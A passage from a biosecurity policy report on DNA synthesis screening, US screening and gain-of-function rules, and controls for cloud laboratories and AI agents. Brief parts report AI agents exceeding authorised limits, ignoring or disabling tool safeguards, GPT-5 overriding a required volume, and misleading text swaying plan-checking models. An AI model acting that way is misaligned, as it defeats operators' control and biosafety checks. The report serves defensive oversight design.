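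They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of harmless sequences it let through, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. A tool that correctly classified 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and 90 of 100 harmless ones would score 0.8, and one that got 75 of each right would score 0.5.

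Without further changes, two of the tools performed about as well on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides as they did on whole sequences. The third missed more of the dangerous sequences as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four companies' tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

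These results are reassuring about today's widely used design tools. But the follow-up by Wittmann and colleagues included only sequences that at least three of the four screening tools had flagged in the original study. It therefore shows that detection carries over from whole sequences to short pieces, but provides less evidence about designs that most of the screening tools originally missed. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so independent tests would be valuable.

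The spread in scores makes it hard for suppliers to choose a tool. A tool that does well against known threats may do worse against heavily engineered ones, and suppliers have little guidance on which kind of threat should matter more. A supplier that looked only at earlier results might think the four tools equally good, because all of them had already detected natural sequences of concern at 50 nucleotides or less.

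### Screening by function instead of resemblance

Today's screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. This works because proteins with similar sequences usually do similar things, but proteins with quite different sequences can also do the same job. Wittmann and colleagues found that detection fell as designs became less like the natural proteins they were based on. Current AI tools seem largely unable to design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones, but if they become able to, the existing software will stop being useful.

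Function-based screening would try to predict what a sequence does. For a long sequence, software could predict the shape of the protein it encodes and compare it with the shapes of known toxins or viral proteins. Shape is a better clue to function than sequence, but an imperfect one, because proteins with similar shapes can have different functions.

A short sequence encodes too little of the protein for this to work. Software would have to predict the function directly, and nobody knows whether 50 nucleotides hold enough information for that. A short sequence is also less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism, so checking shorter sequences may produce more false alarms. The supplier would probably need to consider the rest of the order and what it knows about the customer.

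Researchers have started to build tools that consider this context. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that a team led by scientists at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that checking each piece of an order separately can miss a hidden toxin sequence. The team built an algorithm that judges the order as a whole. In their test data, it separated all the safe sequences from the hidden ones, with no false alarms. Real orders are far more varied, so it may not do as well in daily use. The team has given its test data to international organisations that write safety standards.

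According to Wittmann and colleagues, no screening tool that predicts a sequence's function is ready for suppliers to use. But Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the US government planned to require suppliers, from 13 October, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, officials had still not published the guidance they had promised.

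### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It was 15 months late. NTI describes the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
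| Proof that a supplier complies | Mostly the supplier's own statement | Certification, using a screening tool that a federal agency has verified |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covered their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised |
| Reports to the authorities | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Verified screeners report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |

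The policy covers synthetic RNA as well as DNA. Certified companies, called Adherent Suppliers, must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI models used to create a design.

The length threshold is close to the limit of what screening software can do, but the better tools in the July study still worked well at about 50 nucleotides. A supplier can therefore meet the rule if it chooses its software carefully.

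The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the standards for screening. It will also keep the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will try to get test sequences past screening tools and suppliers to find weaknesses. This should make certification much more trustworthy than a company's own promise.

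NIST can build on a test set it already has. In a response to the executive order behind the policy, EBRC (2025), a research consortium for engineering biology, said that the test set was effective and that industry generally supported its standards for passing and failing. A good test set needs regular additions, though, because a company could tune its software to old test items and still miss new designs.

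A new benchtop synthesizer can work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. Scientists can still make a short piece of harmless DNA at any hour, but the machine now does a check that a DNA company would otherwise have done.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027. NIST has to write the rules and test the tools in that time, and suppliers may then have to change their software.

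### What the critics say

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang [王], 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening. But he points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If the agency falls behind, suppliers could face a deadline before they know which tools pass, much as they did in October.

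Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse but finds some of its key terms vague. He sees the 50-nucleotide threshold as a weakness because a determined attacker might still get around it. Lowering the threshold further would help only if the software could tell dangerous short sequences from harmless ones, and the July study suggests it mostly can't at 25 nucleotides. Better information about whole orders and customers looks more promising.

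Esvelt also expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. An institution could reduce this work by giving most of the routine checks to its purchasing department and sending the biosafety officer only orders that contain a sequence of concern.

Gronvall objects that the policy's new rules apply only to new benchtop synthesizers, when many are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. She also notes that scientists can alter DNA without ordering a synthetic version. She supports screening, but would like more money to go to vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

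Privately funded orders are still the largest gap. A supplier that serves both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient. Esvelt hopes that many will. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a malicious buyer would look for that kind of supplier.

Certification may make this gap easier to find. Monrad and colleagues want bad actors to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through. But scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who sees the list can work out which ones are missing. Requiring every supplier to screen would largely solve this problem.

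### Extending the rule to every buyer

In an open letter dated 3 June, five months before the policy came out, researchers and companies asked Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). National security experts and former White House officials also signed it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. These executives gave up little by signing, because the duty would fall on other companies. American DNA manufacturers signed as well, which is stronger evidence that the industry can accept such a law.

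The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act is the main attempt to make screening DNA orders a legal requirement in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen their orders and customers. It would also set up a site at NIST to test new biosecurity tools and have the government look for gaps in its existing powers.

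The bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, regardless of who funds the research. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and tests that imitate an attacker. A second bill, H.R. 10197, has been with a House committee since August.

NTI wants Congress to combine the two. Its preferred law would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules and require a review every two years. NIST would test screening tools against AI-designed sequences as well as natural ones. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future president could revise. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so unless it acts very quickly, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

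California is considering its own law, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but thinks rules that vary by state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. A national law would suit a supplier that ships everywhere, although a state law might pressure Congress to pass one.

Even a national law would not cover foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may spread screening more effectively than diplomacy, since foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell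 there.

This would work best on large exporters. A small supplier that sells only at home would need a local law or a cheap way to comply. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of developing screening tools as one of the barriers. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India maintain screening software affordably for laboratories at home and in other developing countries. Suppliers will need maintenance like this as long as AI design tools keep improving, because software that passes a test today may miss next year's designs.

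## Securing automated laboratories, AI agents and laboratory data

A customer can send a cloud laboratory a biological sample that no DNA supplier has checked, along with instructions for what the robots should do with it. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) warn in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that a government or group trying to make a weapon could use such a laboratory to get access to equipment it lacks or to hide what it is doing.

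The laboratory's software also records which organism went into which machine, in what amount and for how long, while an AI developer sees only a conversation and a DNA supplier sees only a sequence. This fuller view is the main argument for having the laboratory enforce its own limits, regardless of the instructions it receives from a customer or an AI model.

Misusing a cloud laboratory would still be hard. Brockmann and colleagues point out that a customer needs laboratory experience to plan and troubleshoot an experiment. Robots can't yet perform some techniques, and an attempt to make a weapon in large quantities would very probably attract attention. There are also few of these laboratories. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges biosecurity specialists to concentrate on what matters most, because exaggerating the risk could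 alienate people whose help they need.

These are good reasons not to spend heavily on this threat alone, but the same controls also prevent accidents, wasted materials and data theft. The small number of operators should also make it easier to agree on common rules.

### The OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks experiment

In February 2026, OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The companies wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacterial cells. Scientists use it to test proteins quickly because they don't have to grow living cells. The team chose a harmless protein that glows green, so a machine could measure how much each mixture produced.

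GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. Ginkgo's robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote laboratory notes and designed the next batch. The team ran this cycle six times in six months.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports about the same total but only 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds, so the larger figure seems to include work outside those rounds.

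The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The team took the earlier figures from another group's published results, so this wasn't a side-by-side test. Some of the improvement also came from Ginkgo's staff, who changed the DNA and improved the cell extract after the third round. GPT-5 gained access to the internet and the other group's paper at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

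People also set the goal, wrote all the robots' procedures and decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, staff bought some and added those to the permitted list. They also prepared the materials and loaded the machines.

Software checked every design before the robots ran it. A design had to use the approved ingredients in permitted amounts, include the right controls and repeat each mixture the required number of times. Some designs failed, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

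Two of the 480 plates still had serious mistakes. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team added a rule to prevent a repeat. In the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only two sugars. These mistakes wasted some harmless chemicals, but they show a limit of automatic checks. The software could enforce only the rules that someone had written, so a useless experiment could pass all of them.

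The team designed these checks to make sure the robots could carry out an experiment. A laboratory could use the same kind of software to block hazardous experiments.

### What agents add to biological AI tools

Many biological AI tools are hard to use because a scientist has to choose the right one, prepare the data, interpret the output and often pass it to another tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that agents can take over much of this work. An agent could therefore give someone new abilities without discovering any new science.

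Experts could benefit too, because an agent can coordinate several tools and search far more designs than a person could. The Forum therefore recommends testing agents and tools together as well as separately.

Agents can already do some physical laboratory work through robots. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory tests in which scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. In another project, agents used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people did by hand. The tasks were well defined, so these results don't show that an agent could run an unfamiliar project alone. But o4-mini-high is an old model, and current agents can probably do more.

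Agents also need different monitoring from chatbots. A single message may reveal a dangerous request to a chatbot, but the warning signs from an agent may be scattered across its code, its tool use and the data it opens. The Frontier Model Forum suggests extra authorisation, logs and human review for higher-risk work. It cites a RAND experiment suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools aren't enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum, whose members build these agents, presents most of its suggestions as optional.

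In several incidents outside biology in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. Telling an agent to stay within its limits is therefore a weak control unless other software enforces them.

### Controls for a cloud laboratory

**Customer checks.** A new customer generally has to give a cloud laboratory personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information. The operator should verify these and ask who will be responsible for each project. Feldman and colleagues' proposal that institutions vouch for their scientists would work well here, though a secret government programme could hide behind a real university. An AI agent should have its own account, linked to a named person who is responsible for what it does.

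The operator also needs to know which country the customer is in, because sending a dangerous pathogen to a laboratory abroad may require an export licence, and so may sending back the results. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their export controls, publishes lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. A laboratory can use these lists to decide which requests need closer attention.

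**Permitted organisms and procedures.** A laboratory can set its software to accept only organisms, materials and procedures on an approved list. This is safer than blocking only those on a banned list, because staff have to review anything unfamiliar before the robots use it.

The software also needs to check the whole experiment, because steps that are acceptable individually may be hazardous in combination. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) presents a prototype that does this by converting instructions from different laboratory systems into a common format, mapping how the steps fit together and checking them against rules the laboratory can change. Gault built it at a hackathon, so it is better evidence that such a check is possible than that it is reliable.

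Customers can often change an experiment while it is running, so the software should check each change as well as the original plan.

A person should approve any hazardous or unusual step, such as using a new organism, making a much larger amount than usual or sending a biological product to a new address. An institution can make many of these decisions in its review before a project begins.

Approving every routine step would take too long. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of GPT-5's 480 plates would have taken 80 hours, while spending two hours on the plan for each of the six rounds would have taken 12. A reviewer with only six plans to read is also less likely to start approving them unread.

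Each agent should have a least-privilege account, which allows it to do only what its task requires. An agent that designs plates needs to submit designs and read its own results, but not to order DNA, rewrite the robots' procedures or see other customers' data. It should never be able to approve its own requests. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, so two people should have to agree before anyone changes the approved list or the agent's permissions.

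**Spending and volume limits.** A spending limit stops a faulty agent from using up a month's materials overnight. A limit on the volume of each product can allow research while blocking larger-scale production. GPT-5's 36,000 mixtures would have filled less than three litres in total, assuming four 20-microlitre samples of each. The laboratory could therefore allow a very large search and still stop a request for a litre of one product. A volume limit wouldn't stop someone who needed only a tiny amount of something dangerous.

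**Tamper-evident logs.** The laboratory should record each request, approval and action in a way that reveals later changes. One method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The hash for each log entry also depends on the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates each entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall* that someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all the hashes or delete the most recent entries. The laboratory can make either kind of tampering detectable by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to another organisation.

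An automated laboratory should have a stop command that halts the robots, cancels waiting jobs and blocks the AI agent's account. The agent must not be able to cancel this command. The command also has to leave the samples safe, because cutting the power could leave an open container of cells in a cabinet with no airflow. The laboratory should practise using the command on harmless samples.

The table gives rough guesses at the delays in a laboratory that has automated its routine checks.

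| Control | Delay to a routine experiment | Delay to an unusual experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | One or two days for a new customer, then none | Up to a week for an unfamiliar institution |
| Permitted organisms and procedures | Seconds | Hours or days while staff assess the request |
| Human approval | None if staff have approved the round | Hours, or longer if a specialist is away |
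| Least-privilege accounts | None after setup | About an hour to grant another permission |
| Spending and volume limits | None | A few hours to approve an increase |
| Tamper-evident logs | Seconds | Seconds |
| Stop command | An hour or two for each practice | The same, plus lost work if someone stops a safe experiment |

A laboratory with little money should start with restricted accounts, spending and volume limits, logs and a stop command, because they barely slow ordinary work. Human approval can delay an unusual experiment when a specialist is away, so the laboratory should name a deputy for each approver and publish how long decisions take.

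### BioFirewall's checks on a design

BioFirewall is free software that checks an AI agent's plan before anyone orders DNA or starts an experiment. Ali and colleagues built it for projects that edit the human genome, such as gene therapies. A DNA supplier can check the sequence a scientist orders but can't tell where it will go in a patient's genome. In some early gene-therapy trials, patients developed leukaemia after the inserted DNA activated a nearby gene linked to cancer. Many of BioFirewall's checks are therefore about patient safety rather than weapons.

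The screen considers the DNA or protein being delivered, where it will go, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change and how large the change is. It ignores the agent's written explanation and looks only at the technical plan. It combines warning signs with this formula:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

The screen gives each warning sign in an agent's plan a risk score, then combines the scores. For example, scores of 0.3 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.65. Another warning sign can never lower the combined score, so an agent can't offset a hazard by adding reassuring features. The screen then allows the plan, flags it for a person to review or refuses it, and gives the evidence for its decision.

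BioFirewall records its decision on a plan in a signed "design passport". The signature covers the exact plan, so a passport for one design won't work for another. In the example setup, the AI agent can't order DNA without a valid passport showing that BioFirewall allowed the plan.

The user's access tier determines what happens to a flagged plan. A verified user can continue with a review, while an unverified user has to wait. Neither can override a refusal. A session monitor also checks requests together, in case several that look harmless add up to a dangerous plan.

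In one test, a classifier caught 72% of toxin stand-ins and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless proteins, while a simpler check for similar sequences caught about 21% of the stand-ins. However, the 95% interval for the 72% figure runs from 43% to 89%. The released version of BioFirewall also uses a different, simpler classifier, so a laboratory that installs it shouldn't expect the same performance.

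The check on where DNA will go was only modestly useful. When Ali and colleagues compared genes known to cause tumours in mice with other genes, the check ranked the tumour-causing gene as riskier about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The session monitor caught all 120 test attacks, but the team had designed those attacks around the patterns the monitor is built to detect.

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If these plans were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals would be:

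1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1.03%

But the team generated all 288 plans from three templates. Replacing 288 with 3 in the formula raises the limit to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures and don't claim the lower figure would hold in everyday use. A better test would use plans from many real laboratories and count how often the software asks for human review, since these reviews can delay research even if the software refuses nothing.

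In another test, misleading text changed the decisions of two open-weight models that were checking plans, but it couldn't affect BioFirewall, which ignores written explanations. However, BioFirewall relies on another program to turn the agent's request into a technical plan first. If that program makes a mistake or someone tampers with it, BioFirewall will check the wrong plan.

BioFirewall's released software also doesn't verify users' identities itself, and its default signing key is suitable only for development. The team used it mainly with their own AI tool, so it may not work as well with other developers' tools. BioFirewall doesn't control an experiment once it begins, so a cloud laboratory would still need its other safeguards.

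### Protecting data and laboratory software

Brockmann and colleagues warn that hackers could steal sensitive results from a cloud laboratory's software. An operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the data, keeping customers' files separate and deleting its copies once a customer no longer needs them. Deleting files makes the work easier to protect but old results harder to investigate, so the operator and customer should agree on a deletion date at the start.

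The law may do little to protect some of these data. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) reviews policies and laws in several African countries. Data-protection laws in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Uganda and Ghana cover personal information, but none explicitly treats biological sequence data as a separate category, so a virus's genome may get less protection than the name of the patient it came from.

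Masisi and colleagues also found that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention bases its laboratory certification on physical containment and safety, so a laboratory could be certified even if its servers were insecure. Many laboratories in Africa also depend on foreign digital platforms, which makes it harder for local authorities to inspect how those platforms handle data.

Laboratories also need to protect the software that controls their instruments. They can keep the instruments on a separate network, accept only updates signed by the manufacturer and store a clean copy of the software offline. After an update, staff should test the instrument by running a harmless experiment with a known result. The test may take the instrument out of use for a day, so it makes sense to schedule routine updates between projects and install urgent security fixes sooner.

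Altered data can be more harmful than stolen data, because scientists may act on it without knowing anything is wrong. An AI agent can make this worse by using one false result to plan the next experiment. When a scientist approves a sequence, the laboratory can store its hash and compare it with the file's hash just before ordering the DNA or starting the robots. Even a one-letter change would produce a different hash. The comparison takes less than a second, but it can't detect errors in the approved sequence.

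Physical checks can catch some of the errors that hashes miss. Each of Ginkgo's plates included known amounts of the glowing protein, along with mixtures that should and shouldn't produce it. An unexpected result from one of these controls would suggest a problem with the machine, the materials or the data. A laboratory can also sequence DNA when it arrives to check that it matches the order. This may add a day or more, which is easier to justify for a treatment patients will receive than for a quick test of a detergent enzyme.

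Using an outside AI service creates another copy of the laboratory's data. Before scientists upload confidential material, their institution should find out how long the company keeps it, whether it is used to train models and which employees can read it. Even a company that doesn't train on customers' data may have staff read conversations that its safety filters flag. An agent may send the service every file it can open, so scientists should put only the necessary files in its folder.

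Simple rules could be enough for most laboratories. Scientists could use any reputable AI service for public data, an approved service for unpublished work, and a system under the institution's control for patient records or sensitive pathogen data. Running an open-weight model on that system would keep the data inside the institution, but the institution would have to keep and check its own logs. It should also approve useful services quickly, because if approval takes months, some scientists will use personal accounts and the institution won't know what they have shared.

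## The case for research institutions and their biorisk teams

A research institution knows things about a project that AI developers and DNA suppliers don't. It may know that the student who will do the experiment started last month, that the safety cabinet failed its last inspection, and that the project has changed since the grant application. People who want institutions to take the lead argue that nobody can judge risk well without this kind of knowledge.

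NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, partly agrees. Under the draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a biosafety committee could add precautions to an experiment that NIH had already approved, because the committee knows the building and the staff.

The main worry is a conflict of interest, as it is when institutions are asked to vouch for their scientists. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, surveyed its members and sent their comments to NIH. One biosafety officer complained that the same person at a university may hand out grant money, recruit star scientists and oversee compliance.

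### How review works, and why it misses computer work

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory project, starts its review by assessing the risks and proposing a biosafety level. The levels range from 1, where people work at an open bench, to 4, where the laboratory is airtight. The biosafety officer gives technical advice and later inspects the laboratory. The institutional biosafety committee assesses the risks itself, considers the facilities and the team's training, and decides whether the work can start.

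In a dual-use review, a committee considers whether someone could misuse the results or materials. The committee might be satisfied that a laboratory can contain a virus and still worry about what other people could learn from the published paper.

GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that an institution receiving any NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA must follow NIH's current guidelines in all such work. The main US biosafety manual is only advisory. Outside the rules for a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service.

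Most of these rules apply to work with physical material, such as an organism or a piece of DNA. A computational biologist who trains a model on viral genomes may handle neither, so she may never fill in a biosafety form. The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* addresses computer models in a section of voluntary guidance. The committee may first hear about a project when someone wants to test a design in the laboratory, after the model is finished and possibly after its weights have been posted online.

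### What the July 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research meets this definition if it is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or changing which hosts it infects.

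*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. This is an improvement for AI-designed agents, because a new virus wouldn't be on any existing list, but it leaves reviewers with more to decide.

The policy's definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms that can kill any living organism, so it covers bacteriophages, for example, because they kill bacteria. An AI-assisted project to change which bacteria a bacteriophage attacks would seem to match one of the seven outcomes. It would normally fall outside the ban only because nobody expects it to harm society, and a reviewer has to make that judgement.

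The rules for a design that came from a computer depend on what the team does next and who pays for it.

| AI-assisted work | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| Training a model or designing an agent entirely on a computer | Does not prohibit it, unless an entity of concern takes part |
| Federally funded plan to make an agent from a computer design, where the work could potentially meet the definition | Allows funding only after independent federal review |
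| Federally funded plan that meets the definition | Prohibits funding |
| Privately funded work that meets or could meet the definition, at an institution with federal life sciences money | Requires the institution to look for such work and report it every year |
| The same work at an institution without federal money | Encourages equivalent oversight |

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, she works with an institutional review entity, a group of at least five people with life sciences expertise, to write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, she and the review entity prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous gain-of-function research. A federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

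That body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project isn't covered. A scientist whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules risks the same loss of federal funding as under the DNA screening policy.

Institutions have until 16 January 2027, counting from the policy's date of 20 July, to set up their review entities, name an official contact and establish annual training. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, research already identified as potentially dangerous was still paused in early September, pending the agency's own requirements.

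The policy's largest gap is the release of models. A team could train a model that designs dangerous agents and publish its weights without planning an experiment that the policy restricts. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to set up an interagency group to monitor AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for research that uses it.

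This choice is defensible because the policy still applies once a federally funded team plans to turn a worrying design into an organism. But someone else could use a published model to make the organism, perhaps with private money or in another country.

Institutions can narrow the gap themselves. The policy requires them to evaluate all their life sciences research against its definitions, and it counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. A biorisk team therefore has good grounds to ask a computational biologist about her project, even if the policy lets her continue.

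### NIH's draft policy and its status

The NIH draft of 19 August 2026 would replace guidelines that date back nearly 50 years. It would cover laboratory research on a wide range of biohazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and genetically modified cells. Any institution that receives NIH money would have to apply it to all its biomedical research on these biohazards, whoever funds it.

AI appears in the definition of a novel agent, a deliberately designed agent that does not exist in nature. If the standard biosafety manual gave neither a risk classification nor a recommended containment level for such an agent, a laboratory would need approval from both NIH and its own committee before making or using it.

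The draft also sets out how to assess an organism built from several sources. Reviewers would look first at the risk group of each source organism, then at what the sequences do, and finally at whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts. They would initially assume that each sequence works as it did in its original host.

This should work fairly well for the AI-designed bacteriophages, which closely resemble natural ones. It works less well for a protein with no close natural relative, because the first step provides little information. Reviewers would then have to rely on a predicted function, possibly from the same model that designed the protein. They should ask for a second prediction from a different tool and require extra containment during the laboratory's first tests.

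Some microbiologists would prefer more local control. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records a suggestion that biosafety officers be given more power and autonomy, as an alternative to NIH approval for certain experiments. For AI-designed organisms, there is a good argument for starting with national approval, because few local officers will have seen one, while NIH could learn from cases across the country. NIH could later hand familiar cases to local reviewers. The draft takes a similar approach to requests to work at lower containment, which committees could approve themselves once NIH had allowed the same kind of research.

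A project done entirely on a computer would still fall outside the draft, which covers only research in laboratory settings. But institutions could give their committees extra responsibilities, so a university could ask its committee to review high-risk models without waiting for NIH to require it.

Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH does not seem to have announced a final policy since. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH published the final version. If that happened in December 2026, the rules would begin in June 2027. Until the new rules take effect, institutions have to follow the current guidelines.

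### How Canada compares

GAO compared US biosafety documents with those of ten other members of the G20, a group of major economies. Documents from Canada, Australia and China had language comparable to most of the extra US precautions for high-risk agents and research; those from the other seven did not. GAO compared only the texts and didn't assess enforcement.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires licences for work with dangerous pathogens, even when a company funds the work privately. In the United States, by contrast, many of an institution's duties depend on whether it receives federal grants.

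ABSA's members had mixed views on following Canada's approach. One wanted institutions to enforce incident reporting but saw no need for Canadian-style legislation. Another praised Canada's online information about the risks of biological agents, which helps committees reach similar decisions. The Canadian licence applies to pathogens and toxins, so it doesn't cover a team that only trains a model.

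### Questions for an AI-assisted project

An institution can cover the computational stage with a short form that the principal investigator completes before the project starts. It should include questions about the whole project, from the training data to the laboratory work.

| Subject | What to ask | What should trigger fuller review |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What data will the team use, and are any of them new or restricted? | New data on how a dangerous virus behaves, or data under managed access |
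| Model | Which model and version will the team use, who hosts it, and what safeguards does it have? | Retraining on data the original developer deliberately excluded, or using a model with its biological safeguards off |
| Intended function | What is the design supposed to do, and what else might it do? | A possible effect on how an agent spreads, causes disease or responds to treatment |
| Release plan | Who will receive the paper, code, data and weights? | Open release of a tool at NTI's level 3 or 4, or of restricted data |
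| DNA purchase | Will anyone order DNA or RNA, or make it in the laboratory? | A sequence of concern, or a design unlike anything in nature |
| Automation | What can an AI agent do without asking a person? | Permission to order materials, run equipment or send work to another laboratory |

A project with no triggers could begin as soon as the biosafety officer has read the form. A project with one trigger would need a conversation with the officer. The committee would review projects with two or more triggers, and any plan that might meet the federal definition of dangerous research. The officer should always be able to refer a project to the committee, because a single trigger could be serious enough to need its review. Nobody has tested these cut-offs, and an institution should adjust them after its first few dozen reviews.

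Suppose a hospital team wants to design bacteriophages to treat an infection that antibiotics no longer cure. It plans to retrain an open-weight model on public bacteriophage genomes and study the results on a computer. None of the triggers applies, so the team can start.

Six months later, the team wants to make 20 of the designs. Some are quite unlike known bacteriophages, so the biosafety officer asks what bacteria they might infect and whether they could carry toxin genes. The team then decides to let an AI agent choose the next designs and send them to a cloud laboratory. This is a second trigger for review, so the committee reviews the agent's permissions as well as the biology.

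The committee could approve a range of designs and laboratory procedures in advance, and review the project again only if the team wanted to go beyond them.

### When to review a project again

Under the NIH draft, a committee's approval would last up to three years, and a team would need permission before making any change that might affect the original biosafety assessment. Three years is a long time for a project that uses AI, because the model may improve several times before the approval expires.

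The team should contact the biosafety officer before it:

- makes a physical version of a design for the first time;
- retrains the model on a new kind of data;
- gives an agent access to new equipment or the ability to buy materials;
- switches to a model whose developer reports much greater biological abilities;
- changes what it plans to publish.

It should also get in touch if a result suggests the design does something unexpected. Routine software updates shouldn't require a new form, or scientists will soon stop reporting changes. For longer projects, a short yearly conversation would catch gradual changes that no single event on the list would reveal. The July policy already requires an annual evaluation of projects that have been through federal review.

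Institutions should schedule a separate review before publication. At least two weeks before uploading anything, the principal investigator should tell the biosafety officer what she plans to release. For most projects, the officer could just confirm that the release matches the original plan. For a risky model, the committee might let the team publish the paper but offer the model only through an API, or ask the team to remove one dataset.

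Reviews should have a deadline and a way to appeal, as with decisions about pathogen data. If reviewers want longer than two weeks, they should explain what worries them and let the team publish the rest of the work.

### Approved tools, training and near misses

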